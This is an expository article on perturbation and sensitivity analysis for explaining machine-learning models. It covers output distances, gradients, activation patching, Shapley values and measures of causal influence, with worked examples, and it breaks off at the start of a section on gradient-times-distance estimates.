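# Perturbation response as a measure of model sensitivity, and what it shows about the causal influence of inputs

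## What is perturbed and how the response is measured

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a system's input. In machine learning, researchers perturb a trained model's input to find out how much the output depends on each part of it. They alter one part, keep the rest fixed, and measure how much the output changes. Many tools that explain individual predictions are based on this idea. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) describe earlier scores of feature importance as variants of sensitivity analysis, built on the intuition that the important inputs are those that change the output most when altered.

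A researcher measuring perturbation response has to decide what to alter, by how much, where in the model to measure the effect, and in what unit to express it. Each decision can change which input ranks highest, so two researchers may rank the same inputs differently without either having made a mistake.

### The procedure

A trained model is a function f that takes an input x, made up of parts x₁ to xₙ, and returns an output f(x). In an image classifier, each part is a pixel or one of the pixel's three colour values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 of these colour values (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022, *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*). In a model that works on tables, each part is a column. Rawal and colleagues use a diabetes predictor whose columns include glucose level, age and body mass index. It gave one patient (glucose 99, age 30, body mass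 index 34) a probability of 0.235. In a language model, each part is a token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, study edits such as replacing "male" with "female" in a medical question.

The output is usually a set of raw scores, or logits, one for each possible answer. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials: p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

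The comparison itself takes four steps:

1. Choose an input x.
2. Choose the change, which gives an altered input x̃. It might be a brighter pixel, a patient ten years older or a different word.
3. Run the model on x and on x̃, keeping everything else the same.
4. Compute a distance between f(x) and f(x̃).

According to Rawal and colleagues, perturbation methods assume that one can query the system with new inputs, that it responds to artificial inputs much as it does to real ones, and that its output is continuous, so that changing a few parts of the input normally changes the output. The last condition fails for a system that returns only "yes" or "no". If a language model's software picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, two runs on the same prompt can differ, so researchers who have access to the probabilities tend to compare those.

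Perturbation size and response size are easy to confuse. Perturbation size is how much the researcher changes the input, in a stated unit such as levels of brightness, years of age, or the share of tokens replaced. Response size is how far the output then moves, in a stated distance. Response size measures sensitivity, and the term "perturbation magnitude" also refers to the response when it is used as a measure of sensitivity. A response size still means little without the perturbation size. Suppose that raising glucose by 10 points moves the diabetes predictor's output by 0.03, while raising age by 10 years moves it by 0.05. Age has the larger response, but the calculation does not establish that 10 years and 10 points of glucose are comparable changes.

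In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) shifted, enlarged and rotated five images by varying amounts. They measured how far the numbers computed inside an image classifier moved from their original values, and plotted this distance against the size of the transformation. Small transformations had a dramatic effect at the first layer. The same transformations of the same images had a weaker effect at the top feature layer, where the effect grew roughly in proportion to the shift or enlargement.

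### Distances between outputs

The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of place. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model answering a yes/no question gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 before an edit to the prompt and 0.85 after it.

The simplest distance is the difference in score. Measured as a probability, the score falls from 0.95 to 0.85, a change of 0.10. Measured in log-odds, defined as log(p/(1−p)) for a probability p, it falls from 2.94 to 1.73, a change of 1.21. When there are only two possible answers, the log-odds equal the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", so they are often called the "logit difference".

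Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. It is calculated by squaring the difference between each pair of entries, adding the squares, and taking the square root of the sum. Here "yes" and "no" each change by 0.10, so the distance is 0.141. Researchers use it mostly for the long vectors inside a network.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole probability distributions. For an original distribution P and an altered one Q it is

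KL(P‖Q) = Σ_k P(k) log [P(k)/Q(k)],

where k runs over the possible answers. With logarithms to base 2 the example comes to 0.073 bits. KL divergence is asymmetric (exchanging P and Q gives 0.101 bits) and it has no upper limit, since it grows without bound as Q approaches zero on an answer to which P gives some weight. Jensen-Shannon divergence removes both features. It takes the midpoint M of the two distributions and averages KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M). The result is symmetric and, in base 2, lies between 0 and 1; here it is 0.021.

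Flip rate is the share of cases in which the model's chosen answer changes. In the example, the answer is "yes" both before and after the edit, so it doesn't count as a flip. If the probability of "yes" fell from 0.95 to 0.85 on each of a thousand questions, the flip rate would be zero, although every other distance would be nonzero for each question.

The distances can also rank the same changes differently. The table compares the example with two other changes. One is also a change of 0.10, but it crosses the midpoint. The other, from 99% to 99.9999%, comes from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of the language model Llama-2.

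| Distance | 0.95 → 0.85 | 0.55 → 0.45 | 0.99 → 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Difference in log-odds | 1.21 | 0.40 | 9.22 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.014 |
| KL, original to altered (bits) | 0.073 | 0.029 | 0.119 |
| KL, altered to original (bits) | 0.101 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Jensen-Shannon (bits) | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Answer flips | no | yes | no |

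The third move is by far the largest in log-odds but the smallest in Jensen-Shannon divergence, where the first move is the largest. Only the second move counts toward the flip rate. Even within KL divergence, the third move is the largest in one direction and the smallest in the other.

The appropriate distance depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Forbidden Facts* prefers log-odds because going from 99% to 99.9999% takes a large change in the final logits, and so in the computation that leads to them, even though the probability rises by less than one percentage point. That is a good reason for someone studying the network's internals, but someone who uses the model's predictions will hardly notice the difference and may reasonably prefer probability. Flip rate suits questions about decisions and is sometimes the only measure a closed system allows, but it has less statistical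 power than distances computed on the probabilities.

### Occlusion maps and gradients

Engineers, climate scientists and economists routinely use sensitivity analysis to work out how much of the uncertainty in a mathematical model's output comes from each uncertain input. In its simplest form, the analyst changes one input at a time, returning each to its usual value before changing the next. Another form takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input. In 2013, two papers applied closely related methods to deep image classifiers.

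Zeiler and Fergus tested whether a classifier was locating the object in a picture or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. This produced an occlusion map, and they called the procedure "a sensitivity analysis of the classifier output". In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the square hid the face but left the ball visible, the top prediction became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer corresponded to the text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

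An occlusion map requires one run of the model for every position of the square, while a gradient takes much less computation. The gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ for all the inputs. Each one is the rate at which the output changes with xᵢ when the other inputs are fixed. In terms of the four steps above, it is the signed change in the output divided by the perturbation size, as the perturbation shrinks towards zero.

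*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter et al., 2009) used gradients of class probabilities to explain single predictions. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied a similar technique to deep networks. It approximated the score of a class c near a given image I₀ by a linear function, S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient of the score at I₀. The pixels with the largest absolute values in w need to change least to affect the score most, and a saliency map is a picture of these magnitudes. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes all the entries of w in one backward pass, whereas changing each colour value slightly in turn would take more than 150,000 runs of the network.

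Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of the raw class score, whereas Baehrens and colleagues had used the probability. They also used the raw score in a related technique that generates an image to maximise a class, since a class can gain probability merely because the scores of other classes fall. The same problem affects any perturbation. If the probability of "dog" rises after an edit, the edit may have strengthened the evidence for a dog or weakened the evidence for a cat, and the probability alone does not show which. A gradient describes only small changes, and it can be zero where a larger change would move the output, a condition known as saturation.

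### Changes inside the network

The same procedure works on a model's internal values as well as its input. A network computes its output in layers, and each internal layer produces a vector of numbers called an activation. Researchers can overwrite an activation partway through a run, let the remaining layers finish, and compare outputs as before.

In a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, the activation that researchers most often perturb is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original embedding (the vector that represents a token) and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes its input from this running total and adds its result back in. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A vector added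 early on stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so it can affect every layer that follows. The natural measure of the perturbation's size is the Euclidean length of the added vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream's coordinates, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, and such a rotation also preserves Euclidean length.

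Ablation is an attempt to remove a part of the network or its input. Because a network needs a number in every slot, researchers replace the part's values with ones meant to carry no information about the current input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish zero ablation, which overwrites an activation with zeros, from mean ablation, which uses its average over a dataset. The replacement value is the baseline. The ablation effect is the resulting change in output, and it can depend heavily on the baseline. Zeiler and Fergus ablate part of an input when they cover a patch of the image with a grey square.

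Activation patching makes a narrower change by replacing an activation with one from another run. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one activation with the saved version, and measures how the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change. Both prompts are in English and about a landmark's location, so the patch changes which landmark it is and leaves most other information alone.

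The results of these experiments also depend on the choice of distance. Zhang and Nanda tested this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) by patching GPT-2 XL, a language model, on factual recall and locating the token positions where a patch had the most effect. Their ratio for the prominence of the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 when they measured the response in probability and 1.22 in logit difference. When they instead corrupted the prompt with random noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. Measuring in probability makes that position look much more important, although the choice of distance changes only how the outputs are scored.

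### Other meanings of "sensitivity"

So far sensitivity has been a property of the model's output. The literature on explanations uses the same word for two other things.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, apply it to the explanation. An attribution method gives each input a score for its contribution to a prediction, and one can ask how much those scores change when the input changes slightly. Their max-sensitivity is the largest such change within a radius r of the input x:

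max over ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖,

where Φ(f, x) is the list of scores. This quantity can be zero for a model that responds strongly to its input. Take f(x) = 100x. The output moves by 100 for every unit of x, yet the gradient is 100 everywhere, so an explanation consisting of the gradient never changes. Low sensitivity in this sense is generally welcome, because people have reason to distrust an explanation that shifts with every trivial edit. It is also easy to obtain by cheating, since an explanation that ignores the input and always returns the same scores has a max-sensitivity of zero.

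The other use is the axiom Sensitivity(a), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) require attribution methods to satisfy in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. If an input and a baseline differ in exactly one feature and the model's predictions for them differ, the method must give that feature a nonzero score. Raw gradients violate this axiom wherever the output is saturated. The axiom does not specify how large the score must be, so a method can satisfy it with a score of 0.001 for a feature that moved the prediction from 0 to 1. A companion axiom, Sensitivity(b), requires a score of zero for any variable the function does not depend on. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list both among the axioms for methods based on gradients along a path, and treat the stability of explanations under a separate heading.

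## What "causal influence of an input" means

The "causal influence of an input" can mean any of three things: whether the output depends on the input at all, how much the output would change if the input went from one stated value to another, or how much of a particular output is due to a particular input. The answers can differ even for a very simple model.

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with the formula

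score = 2 × income − 5 × bankruptcy,

where income is in tens of thousands of dollars, and bankruptcy is 1 for applicants with a past bankruptcy and 0 for everyone else. The form also records the month of the application, which the formula does not use. The average income is $40,000 and 2% of applicants have a past bankruptcy, so the average score is 7.9. One applicant earns exactly $40,000 and has never gone bankrupt, and her score is 8.

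| Input | Does the score depend on it? | Change under a stated contrast | Part of this applicant's 0.1-point lead over the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | yes | +2 for an extra $10,000 | 0 |
| Bankruptcy | yes | −5 for a bankruptcy | +0.1 |
| Month | no | 0 for any other month | 0 |

Income has a large effect on the score, but it accounts for none of the gap between this applicant's score and the average score, because her income is average. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that asking how far an input is responsible for an output only makes sense after specifying what the input could have been instead. If this applicant is compared with one who has no income and no bankruptcy, income accounts for all 8 of her points.

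Here, the causal influence of an input means the effect on the output of setting that input from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. Setting an input this way is called an intervention. The amount of influence is defined only for a given contrast (the two settings of the input being compared) and context (the values of the other inputs).

### From a response to a cause

Perturbing an input is a small experiment. The argument for reading its result causally has three premises and a conclusion:

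1. The model computes its output from its inputs, together with any random draws.
2. The experimenter sets one input to a new value.
3. Every other input keeps its value.
4. Therefore, if the output moves by more than it does between repeated runs on the same input, the change to that input caused the movement.

The first premise is much more likely to hold for a computer program than for a patient or an economy. A doctor cannot give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment, but anyone with a copy of a model can run it twice from the same starting point. The premise can fail for an online service if the operator updates the model between the two runs, or if the service stores information from earlier conversations.

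The second premise distinguishes a perturbation test from a comparison of existing cases. Applicants with a past bankruptcy may also have lower incomes, so the difference between their average score and everyone else's may reflect both bankruptcy and income. When the experimenter changes only the bankruptcy entry on a single form, the income stays the same.

The third premise is easy to satisfy in a table but harder in a prompt, where one edit can change several things at once.

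If all three premises hold, a single response larger than the sampling noise is enough to show that the output depends causally on the input. A zero response is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because it covers only the contrast and context that the experimenter tried. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, give an example with three inputs. The classifier returns 1 if x₁ − x₂ is greater than 1 and 0 otherwise, so it does not use x₃. Starting from the input (1, 1, 1), replacing any combination of the inputs with zeros leaves the output at 0. As a result, x₁ gets the same score of zero as x₃, even though raising x₁ to 3 would change the output to 1. Chen, Cai and colleagues propose searching for a neighbourhood of the input in which perturbing a feature is most likely to be both necessary and sufficient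 for a change in the prediction.

### Comparing responses of different sizes

Ranking inputs by influence requires assuming that a larger response means more influence, an assumption the experiment itself does not support. In the loan formula, a bankruptcy moves the score by 5 points, an extra $10,000 of income moves it by 2, and an extra $30,000 moves it by 6. The ranking therefore depends on how much income the experimenter adds.

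A common remedy is to change each input by a typical amount, such as one standard deviation. If incomes have a standard deviation of $15,000, a change of that size moves the score by 3 points. The bankruptcy column has a standard deviation of only 0.14, because so few applicants have a 1, and a change of that size moves the score by 0.7 points. Income now ranks first. If the two columns are independent, income also accounts for about 95% of the variance in scores.

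Both rankings are correct. An applicant who is considering bankruptcy needs to know about the 5 points. The standardised figures are more useful to a bank manager who wants to know why scores vary so much across applicants. Standardising makes the contrasts comparable in how typical they are, which is not the comparison the applicant needs.

Comparing responses to perturbations is safest when the change is the same on both sides. If the same edit to the same prompt moves one model's probability by 0.30 and another's by 0.02, the first model is more sensitive to that edit in that context. Two pixels with the same brightness range can also be compared fairly directly, but income and bankruptcy can't, because they have no common scale.

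### Setting a value and observing it

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for interventions. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among the cases in which X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y when someone sets X to x. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ice cream and drowning. Drownings are more common when ice cream sales are high, so observing high sales raises the expected number of drownings, but setting sales high, for instance by handing out free ice cream in winter, would not raise it.

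With two inputs, the corresponding expectations of Y are

observational: E[Y | X₁ = x₁] = Σ E[Y | x₁, x₂] p(x₂ | x₁)

interventional: E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = Σ E[Y | x₁, x₂] p(x₂),

where both sums run over the values of x₂. The interventional formula holds if X₂ accounts for everything that X₁ and Y have in common, and if X₁ does not itself affect X₂. The formulas differ only in how they weight the values of x₂. Observing X₁ changes what one should expect X₂ to be. Setting X₁ leaves X₂ as it was.

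Using the interventional formula normally requires knowing what causes what, which is often hard to find out. Janzing and colleagues argue that explaining a model requires much less causal knowledge. They distinguish the true features of a person or object from the numbers entered into the program. The two are normally equal, but an experimenter can change an entry without changing the person or object. The entries cause the output, whatever the causal relations among the true features. Suppose a model diagnoses influenza from a patient's temperature. A perturbation test measures the effect of the temperature entry on the model's diagnosis, and the test is valid even though influenza causes the fever in the patient.

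For the same reason, the test does not normally reveal what causes the outcome in the world. Cheng and colleagues worked out when it does. They consider the average change in a model's prediction when a feature goes from 0 to 1 and the other features stay fixed. They prove that this average is nonzero for exactly the direct causes of the outcome under four conditions:

- the model reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data exactly
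- the independences in the data match those in the causal structure
- the data include every relevant variable
- none of the features is an effect of the outcome.

The influenza model fails the last condition. If the outcome has an unrecorded direct cause, and no recorded variable is a cause or an effect of that cause, they consider the causal reading impossible.

### The Shapley value of an unused input

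The distinction between setting and observing has practical consequences for one of the most popular attribution methods. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Let g(T) be what a group T of players can earn by itself, with g = 0 for the empty group. The Shapley value of player i in a team of n is

φᵢ = Σ_T [g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T)] / [n × C(n−1, |T|)],

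where T runs over every group that excludes i, |T| is the number of players in T, and C(n−1, |T|) is the number of such groups of that size. An equivalent recipe is to let the players join one at a time in every possible order, record how much the earnings rise when i joins, and take the average. The values of all the players add up to the winnings of the full team.

To apply this to a model, researchers treat the inputs as players. A group's earnings are the expected output when only that group's inputs are known, minus the model's average output. The remaining inputs can be given values in two ways. The observational, or conditional, version averages over real cases that share the known values. The interventional, or marginal, version sets the known inputs and draws the rest from their usual distribution, whether or not the two sets of values occur together in real cases.

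Janzing and colleagues show the difference with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which does not use x₂. In the data, X₁ and X₂ are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The expected output is then as follows:

| Known inputs | Observational | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | x₂ | 1/2 |
| both | x₁ | x₁ |

With observational expectations, x₂ contributes x₂ − 1/2 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second. Because the two inputs are equal, x₂ − 1/2 is the same as x₁ − 1/2, and the average contribution is x₁/2 − 1/4. The unused input x₂ therefore gets a score of +0.25 when both inputs are 1 and −0.25 when both are 0, which is half the credit, and x₁ gets the other half. With interventional expectations, x₂ contributes nothing in either order, so its score is 0 and x₁ gets all the credit.

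Partial correlation is enough to give an input the model ignores a nonzero observational Shapley value. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, considers a linear model with two inputs that each have mean 0 and variance 1 and have correlation ρ. If x₁ has coefficient zero and x₂ has coefficient β₂, the observational Shapley value of x₁ is ρβ₂x₁/2.

SHAP is a widely used software package for computing Shapley values. Its creators, Lundberg and Lee, defined the values with observational expectations but approximated them with interventional ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation correct and the definition mistaken. They wrote their paper partly to discourage other researchers from trying to improve the software by bringing it closer to its definition.

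### Explaining the model or the data

Interventional expectations can require running the model on inputs that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 in the example above. Rozenfeld mentions a model with columns for age and driving licence, where the same procedure would produce inputs describing licensed drivers who are too young to drive. A model's output on such inputs may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones.

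Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is better in general. Interventional values are suited to explaining a particular model, and observational values to using a model to learn about the data. They used health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional values gave body mass index no credit, while the observational values gave it some because it correlates with the other features. They think this could help detect bias, since a model can depend on a sensitive attribute through its correlates even after its developers have removed the attribute.

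Two further experiments support their proposal to different degrees. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their mean values in that order. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more. This result is almost mathematically guaranteed, because in a model that is linear in the log-odds, the interventional Shapley value of a feature is β(x − μ), its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and setting the feature to its mean changes the log-odds by exactly that amount.

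The second experiment's result was less predictable. Chen and colleagues took gene expression data from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. Researchers in this field more often use the elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated genes during training. With the elastic net, interventional values also spread credit across correlated genes, so some of the advantage of observational values came from the choice of regression.

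Rozenfeld rejects the compromise. He shows that, for two features, the observational Shapley values are the average of two causal analyses, one in which x₁ affects x₂ and one in which x₂ affects x₁. The observational version therefore adds causal links that may not exist, so he recommends against using it with correlated features. He regards the unrealistic inputs of the interventional version as a practical problem that researchers can at least partly solve. His objection applies strongly to anyone who reads an observational score as the effect of an input on the output, but it has little force if the goal is only to learn what a feature reveals about the output, since correlation is enough for that. A perturbation test sets inputs, so it corresponds to the interventional version.

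### Measures of causal strength

Several researchers have tried to define the strength of a cause, both in models and in the world. Their definitions differ most clearly when a change has a large effect but rarely happens. For example, a simpler bank might refuse every applicant with a past bankruptcy and accept everyone else.

The simplest measure is the average causal effect, which for a yes/no input and a yes/no output is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)). Here the effect of bankruptcy on refusal is 1, the largest possible value, however few applicants have gone bankrupt. But the average effect can be 0 even when changing the input always changes the output. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two independent fair coins, X and Z, where the output Y is 1 if exactly one coin shows heads. Turning X from tails to heads raises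 Y if Z is tails and lowers it if Z is heads. The two cases are equally likely, so the average effect is 0.

Their own measure treats the link from X to Y as a wire. They cut the wire and feed the loose end with random values of X, drawn with their usual frequencies but independently of everything else. The strength of the link is the KL divergence between the original joint distribution of all the variables and the distribution after the cut. When Y has one other cause Z, this is

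Σ P(x, y, z) log [P(y | x, z) / Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)].

In the coin example, the strength is 1 bit. The paper explains the cut with the example of patients who decide whether to have a vaccine. Cutting the link from their decision to infection corresponds to giving the same number of doses to patients at random, whatever their age or wishes. In a table of data, shuffling the column for X can imitate the cut.

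If X is the only cause of Y, the strength equals their mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For the bank, it is 0.14 bits when 2% of applicants have a past bankruptcy and 1 bit when half of them do, even though the bank's rule is the same. Janzing and colleagues also considered channel capacity, the highest mutual information that any distribution of X could produce, which doesn't depend on how often each input actually occurs. They say it measures potential influence, while mutual information measures factual influence. They chose mutual information because it better reflects the changes that often occur, and because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. The second reason matters less for a trained model, since a researcher can run it on rare inputs as many times as needed.

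Their strength is also an average over cases, so it doesn't show how the influence differs from one case to another, as *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) points out. For example, 0.14 bits is a poor description of what happened to a refused applicant with a bankruptcy.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a cause's degree of responsibility in a single case as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause alone. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of her voters has a responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If she wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. A perturbation test that changed one vote at a time would find no response in the 11–0 election.

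The refused applicant's bankruptcy has a responsibility of 1, since changing it alone would reverse the decision. Responsibility depends on the number of changes needed, regardless of how probable they are. A companion measure, the degree of blame, does take probability into account. It is the expected responsibility given what someone knew before acting. If only one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet and nobody knows which, the marksman who has it bears a responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine bear 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, also reviews a refined definition of cause that includes normality and typicality, because they affect what people are willing to call a cause.

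| Measure, for the bank's rule | 2% of applicants have a bankruptcy | 50% do |
|---|---|---|
| Average causal effect | 1 | 1 |
| Channel capacity | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Strength by cutting the link | 0.14 bits | 1 bit |
| Degree of responsibility, for a refused applicant | 1 | 1 |

*Causation in biology* (2010), by the philosopher James Woodward, instead distinguishes causes by how specific they are. A causal relationship is more specific the closer it comes to the ideal of one cause with one effect, and a specific cause allows fine control of its effect. In the original loan formula, income works like a dial because each income gives a different score, while bankruptcy works like a switch because it has only two values. Bankruptcy would be less specific than income even if it moved the score by 50 points, regardless of how rare it is. Response size for a single contrast cannot distinguish a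 dial from a switch, because it compares only two settings.

### Causal and predictive irrelevance

A feature can affect an outcome and still be useless for predicting it. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate different kinds of relevance by defining what it means for a feature to have none:

- A feature is functionally null if changing it never changes the value of the prediction function, whatever the other features are.
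- It is risk-null if the best predictor without it has the same expected error as the best predictor with it.
- It is causally null if no intervention on it changes the distribution of the outcome.

One measure of a feature's causal relevance is the largest difference between the outcome distributions for any two of its values. A change that almost never happens therefore counts as much as a common one.

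In one example, X determines M, and M determines the outcome Y, which is an event in the world. Intervening on X changes Y, so X is causally relevant. But anyone who already knows M can leave X out without predicting Y less accurately. If a model predicts Y from M alone, changing its entry for X does not change its output, and a perturbation test would correctly show this. Conversely, ice cream sales can improve a forecast of drownings without causing any.

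The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁/2 + x₂/2 shows how functional relevance differs from predictive relevance. If the two features are always equal in the data, either one predicts the outcome perfectly, so dropping the other does not reduce accuracy. The function still depends on both features. For example, changing x₁ from 0 to 2 while x₂ stays at 0 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Raskutti and colleagues tested a noisy version of this case with artificial data, in which three pairs of nearly identical features determined the outcome. They scored the features with several methods, using the true function where possible so that fitting errors would not affect the results. One method, leave-one-covariate-out, measures how much the prediction error rises when a predictor cannot use a feature. It gave all six features low importance, because the other member of each pair made up for the loss. Permutation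 importance, which shuffles a feature's values without changing the function, gave high importance to both members of each pair. A researcher who deleted all six features because of their low scores would lose all the information in the data about the outcome.

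## Sensitivity to small changes

Local sensitivity is response size per unit of perturbation size, for a small change at one input. To measure it for input xᵢ, a researcher adds a small step h to xᵢ, leaves the other inputs alone, and computes

[f(x₁, …, xᵢ + h, …, xₙ) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ)] / h.

This ratio is a finite difference. As h shrinks towards zero, it approaches the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is one entry of the gradient. Both are signed, so they also indicate whether the output rises or falls as xᵢ increases.

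Computing a finite difference requires only running the model, whereas backpropagation requires access to the network itself. But the step size h can't be arbitrarily small, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* when they changed features by less than 1% of their range and their networks' outputs sometimes did not change.

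A slope also depends on the unit of the input. In the loan formula from the previous section, score = 2 × income − 5 × bankruptcy, with income in tens of thousands of dollars. Changing the unit of income changes which input has the steeper slope:

| Unit of income | Slope for income | Slope for bankruptcy | Steeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.2 | −5 | bankruptcy |
| $10,000 | 2 | −5 | bankruptcy |
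| $100,000 | 20 | −5 | income |

The bank gives every applicant the same score in all three cases. In general, multiplying the numbers in a column by c divides its slope by c. This matters little for the pixels of an image, which share a scale. In a table with mixed units, ranking the columns by gradient partly reflects an arbitrary choice of units.

### Sensitivity and attribution

The slope for income is 2 points per $10,000. Multiplying it by the applicant's income of $40,000 gives an attribution of 8 points, which is the same in any unit of income, since 0.2 × 40 = 2 × 4 = 20 × 0.4. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, use units to distinguish sensitivity, which is in units of output per unit of input, from attribution, which is in units of output.

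The two can rank inputs in opposite orders even in a linear model. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a formula that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂.

The slope is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so an investor with a spare dollar should put it into the second. Suppose she has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Her capital will be $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. The second investment has the greater sensitivity, and the first has the greater attribution. Ancona and colleagues call these "local" and "global" attribution, respectively, where "global" means relative to a baseline, not averaged over many inputs.

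Mamalakis and colleagues give another example, the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) with both inputs at 0. The output is 0 + 1 = 1. The slope is cos(0) = 1 for x₁ and −sin(0) = 0 for x₂, so the output is sensitive only to x₁. But the whole output comes from the cosine term, so they attribute all of it to x₂.

That attribution relies on reading the two terms off the formula. Replacing x₂ with 0 would not change the output, because x₂ is already 0, and multiplying each slope by its input would also give x₂ a score of 0. Replacing x₂ with π/2, where the cosine is 0, would lower the output by 1. Mamalakis and colleagues criticise methods that automatically give any zero-valued input a score of zero, though they add that such scores can be informative as explanations relative to an all-zero baseline.

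### Two ways for a slope to mislead

A slope of zero does not mean that the input is irrelevant. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is an example of saturation. ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so f(x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the slope is 0. Lowering x to 1.5, or even to 1, has no effect, but lowering it to 0.5 or 0 reduces the output to the same value.

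Classifiers partly saturate when they are confident. The slope of a probability p with respect to its log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. If the researcher measures the output as a probability, every gradient is multiplied by this factor and shrinks when the prediction is confident, which is one reason to use the raw score.

A slope can also be steep when the input hardly matters. Consider

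f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂).

The slope for x₁ is always 1. The slope for x₂ is 10 cos(1000x₂), which reaches 10. At x₂ = 0, a ranking by gradient puts x₂ far ahead of x₁. Yet the sine term always lies between −0.01 and 0.01, so no change in x₂, however large, can move the output by more than 0.02. Finite differences starting from x₂ = 0 reveal the problem as the step grows:

| Step in x₂ | Change in output | Change per unit of step |
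|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 9.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.0084 | 8.41 |
| 0.01 | −0.0054 | −0.54 |
| 0.1 | −0.0051 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.0083 | 0.01 |

These numbers are all correct. If the inputs can change by only 0.0001, changing x₂ has ten times the effect of changing x₁.

Deep networks may have a similar problem. Mamalakis and colleagues trained an image network to count atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of water vapour, in maps from climate simulations. The gradient maps were too noisy for them to draw reliable conclusions about the network's strategy. They attribute the noise to "gradient shattering", which increases with network depth. A noisy gradient can still be the correct derivative, but it may describe the network's response to changes far smaller than any a climate scientist would care about.

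### When slope times distance equals the effect of removal

Researchers often estimate the effect of an ablation by multiplying a gradient by the distance to a baseline, which takes little compute. A short calculation shows when this works.

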